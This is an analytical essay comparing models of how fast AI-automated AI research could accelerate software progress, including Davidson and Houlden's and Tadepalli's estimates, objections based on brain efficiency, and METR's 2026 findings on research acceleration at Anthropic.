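Davidson and Houlden use this distance in a model of what happens once AI can do all of a company's AI research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while the amount of computing power stays fixed. They assume that training such an AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, four orders of magnitude more than a person's learning takes. They allow for this gap being two orders of magnitude smaller or larger, which gives a range of 2 to 6. They then add the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, so software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after that point.

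Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, *r*. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Better software supplies more AI research, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* measures how much extra researchers help when working at the same time. The median values are 1.2 for *r* and 0.3 for *p*. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by how much AI research it can supply, has recently doubled every three months. They expect full automation to make progress about eight times as fast at first, so the first doubling takes 11 days. The next doubling takes about 3% less time.

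The distance to the limit determines how long this acceleration lasts. In the model, *r* falls steadily as software improves, from 1.2 at the start to zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when *r* reaches 1, which happens after a sixth of the distance. With the median distance of 11 orders of magnitude, software is then about 70 times as efficient as at the start. If the brain does ten times the assumed amount of computation, software is about 45 times as efficient at that point, and if the brain does a tenth of that amount, 100 times.

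A different brain estimate could matter more at the start. Davidson and Houlden assume AI does as much research per FLOP as a human brain. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a company running 10²¹ FLOP/s has the equivalent of a million people, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 human researchers. If the brain runs at 10¹⁶, the company has 100 for each. In their simplest model of research, cutting both the number of copies and their speed from 30 to 10 lowers the initial speed-up from 15-fold to about 6-fold.

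They ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress in one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. A year of progress means the combined gains from better software and more computing in a recent year, although only software improves in the model. The 60% is conditional on AI having already automated the research, so it isn't a forecast that such fast progress will happen by any particular date.

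Having a lot of room to improve doesn't guarantee that AI will improve quickly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that progress comes in rounds, since someone has to build and train each improved system before it can help with the next. If a round can never take less than some fixed time, progress can still accelerate, but it cannot become infinite by a particular date, as it does in some simpler models. When Davidson and Houlden assumed that part of each software gain goes toward shortening training runs, their 60% estimate hardly changed. Their result requires only a few very productive years' worth of improvement, not infinite growth.

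### A model without the brain

Tadepalli asks whether recent trends are strong enough for an explosion to sustain itself, which avoids the question of limits. For that to happen in his model, AI must become cheaper to run on tasks it can already do, because that increases the number of automated researchers. It must also take over new research tasks quickly enough that the work left to people doesn't stall progress.

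For the first requirement, he compares the growth in efficiency with the growth in research effort. He estimates that the computing needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the number of researchers grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires. For the second, he uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. His central estimate here is 3.45, which leaves a comfortable margin.

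When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

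The 49% and Davidson and Houlden's 60% are estimates of different things, so their closeness doesn't mean that one supports the other. Tadepalli's model has no upper limit on software. It can estimate whether an explosion would start, but its result would be the same whether software were three orders of magnitude from its limit or thirty. Davidson and Houlden need a comparison with the brain, or some substitute, to estimate how far the explosion would go. They also use the distance to the limit to estimate *r*, which they reduce from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expect software to have used up three of about ten remaining orders of magnitude by 2030. If they had assumed that only seven remained instead of ten, the same method would have given an *r* just under 1, and progress would slow from the beginning.

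His model leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If that is what limits research, even very efficient AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

### Can software reach the brain's efficiency?

One objection is that 10²⁴ FLOP covers a person's learning but not the evolution that made it possible. Cotra estimated that evolution took 10⁴¹ FLOP. A company with 10²¹ FLOP/s could do only about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, a tiny fraction of that. The usual figure for training a model also leaves out failed experiments, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But while it shows that an efficient learner exists, it doesn't show that anyone has enough compute to find one.

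But Cotra also argued that researchers can search more efficiently than evolution did. Once someone finds an efficient method, every later model can use it without repeating the search. These are good reasons to expect the search to take far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, though nobody knows how much less.

The brain's methods may also depend on its hardware, which keeps memory and computation together. A brain-like algorithm might need only 10²⁴ FLOP in theory but leave a graphics chip idle most of the time, waiting for data from memory. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that evolution developed the brain's hardware and software together, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

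Computers allow methods that brains can't use. A program can apply the same parameters in many parts of a network, and it can adjust every connection using an error measured at the network's output. Davidson and Houlden therefore count escaping the brain's limits as a gain. But today's models already use both methods, train on far more data than a person gets, and don't need sleep. GPT-6 Astra had all these advantages and still used around 1,000 times as much training compute as Cotra's estimate for a person. Either its learning algorithm is even further behind the brain's than that ratio suggests, which would leave more room for improvement, or the advantages help less than Davidson and Houlden think, which would leave less room.

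GPT-6 Astra used some of its extra computation to learn about far more subjects than one person does, so better software would not necessarily eliminate the need for that computation.

A third objection is that saving data tends to require more computation, as it did in the experiments on limited text. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the gap in data to become a similar saving in computation. It doesn't apply to Forethought's first five orders of magnitude, which are based on a comparison of computation rather than data. The objection is harder to dismiss for the further gains. Davidson and Houlden note that producing high-quality training data may itself take a lot of computing, which would use up part of the gain from better teaching.

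Past progress is another reason for caution. Davidson and Houlden found no gain in training efficiency larger than GPT-2's, which was two orders of magnitude in three years. They also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Most of the twelve orders of magnitude lie well beyond anything researchers have achieved, though that doesn't prove such large gains are impossible.

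### What faster research at Anthropic shows

How much further AI can improve matters sooner if AI is already speeding up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

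METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

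Other evidence on the pace of progress is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. It found no acceleration on the fourth.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more productive researchers would have to be for METR's estimate to hold. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so they must be arriving about two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easier ideas are found first.

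*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), a November reply to METR, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. Counting that growth in computing lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters for the explosion models, which hold computing fixed, because an acceleration that depends on extra chips would weaken if the supply of chips stopped growing.

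METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly software progress is using up whatever room for improvement remains. Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, with chips and software each contributing half an order of magnitude. If overall progress doubled while the contribution from chips stayed the same, software now contributes 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude would last eight years.

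The pace is very weak evidence about whether those twelve exist. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2 and software improves by one order of magnitude. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls to 1.0 if the limit was six orders of magnitude away and to about 1.13 if it was sixteen. Each doubling would then take the same time as the last in the first case and about 2% less in the second. Estimates of *r* range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so they are too imprecise to detect that difference.

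Continued acceleration is some evidence that AI isn't very close to its limit, because research would get much harder near the limit. But this evidence covers only the well-specified tasks METR could measure, and more experiments or more AI labour could hide worsening returns for a while. A better test would track how much computation it takes to reach a fixed ability and how much research effort each improvement requires. If each doubling of effort produced steadily smaller improvements, forecasters could estimate the limit from AI's own record instead of from the brain.
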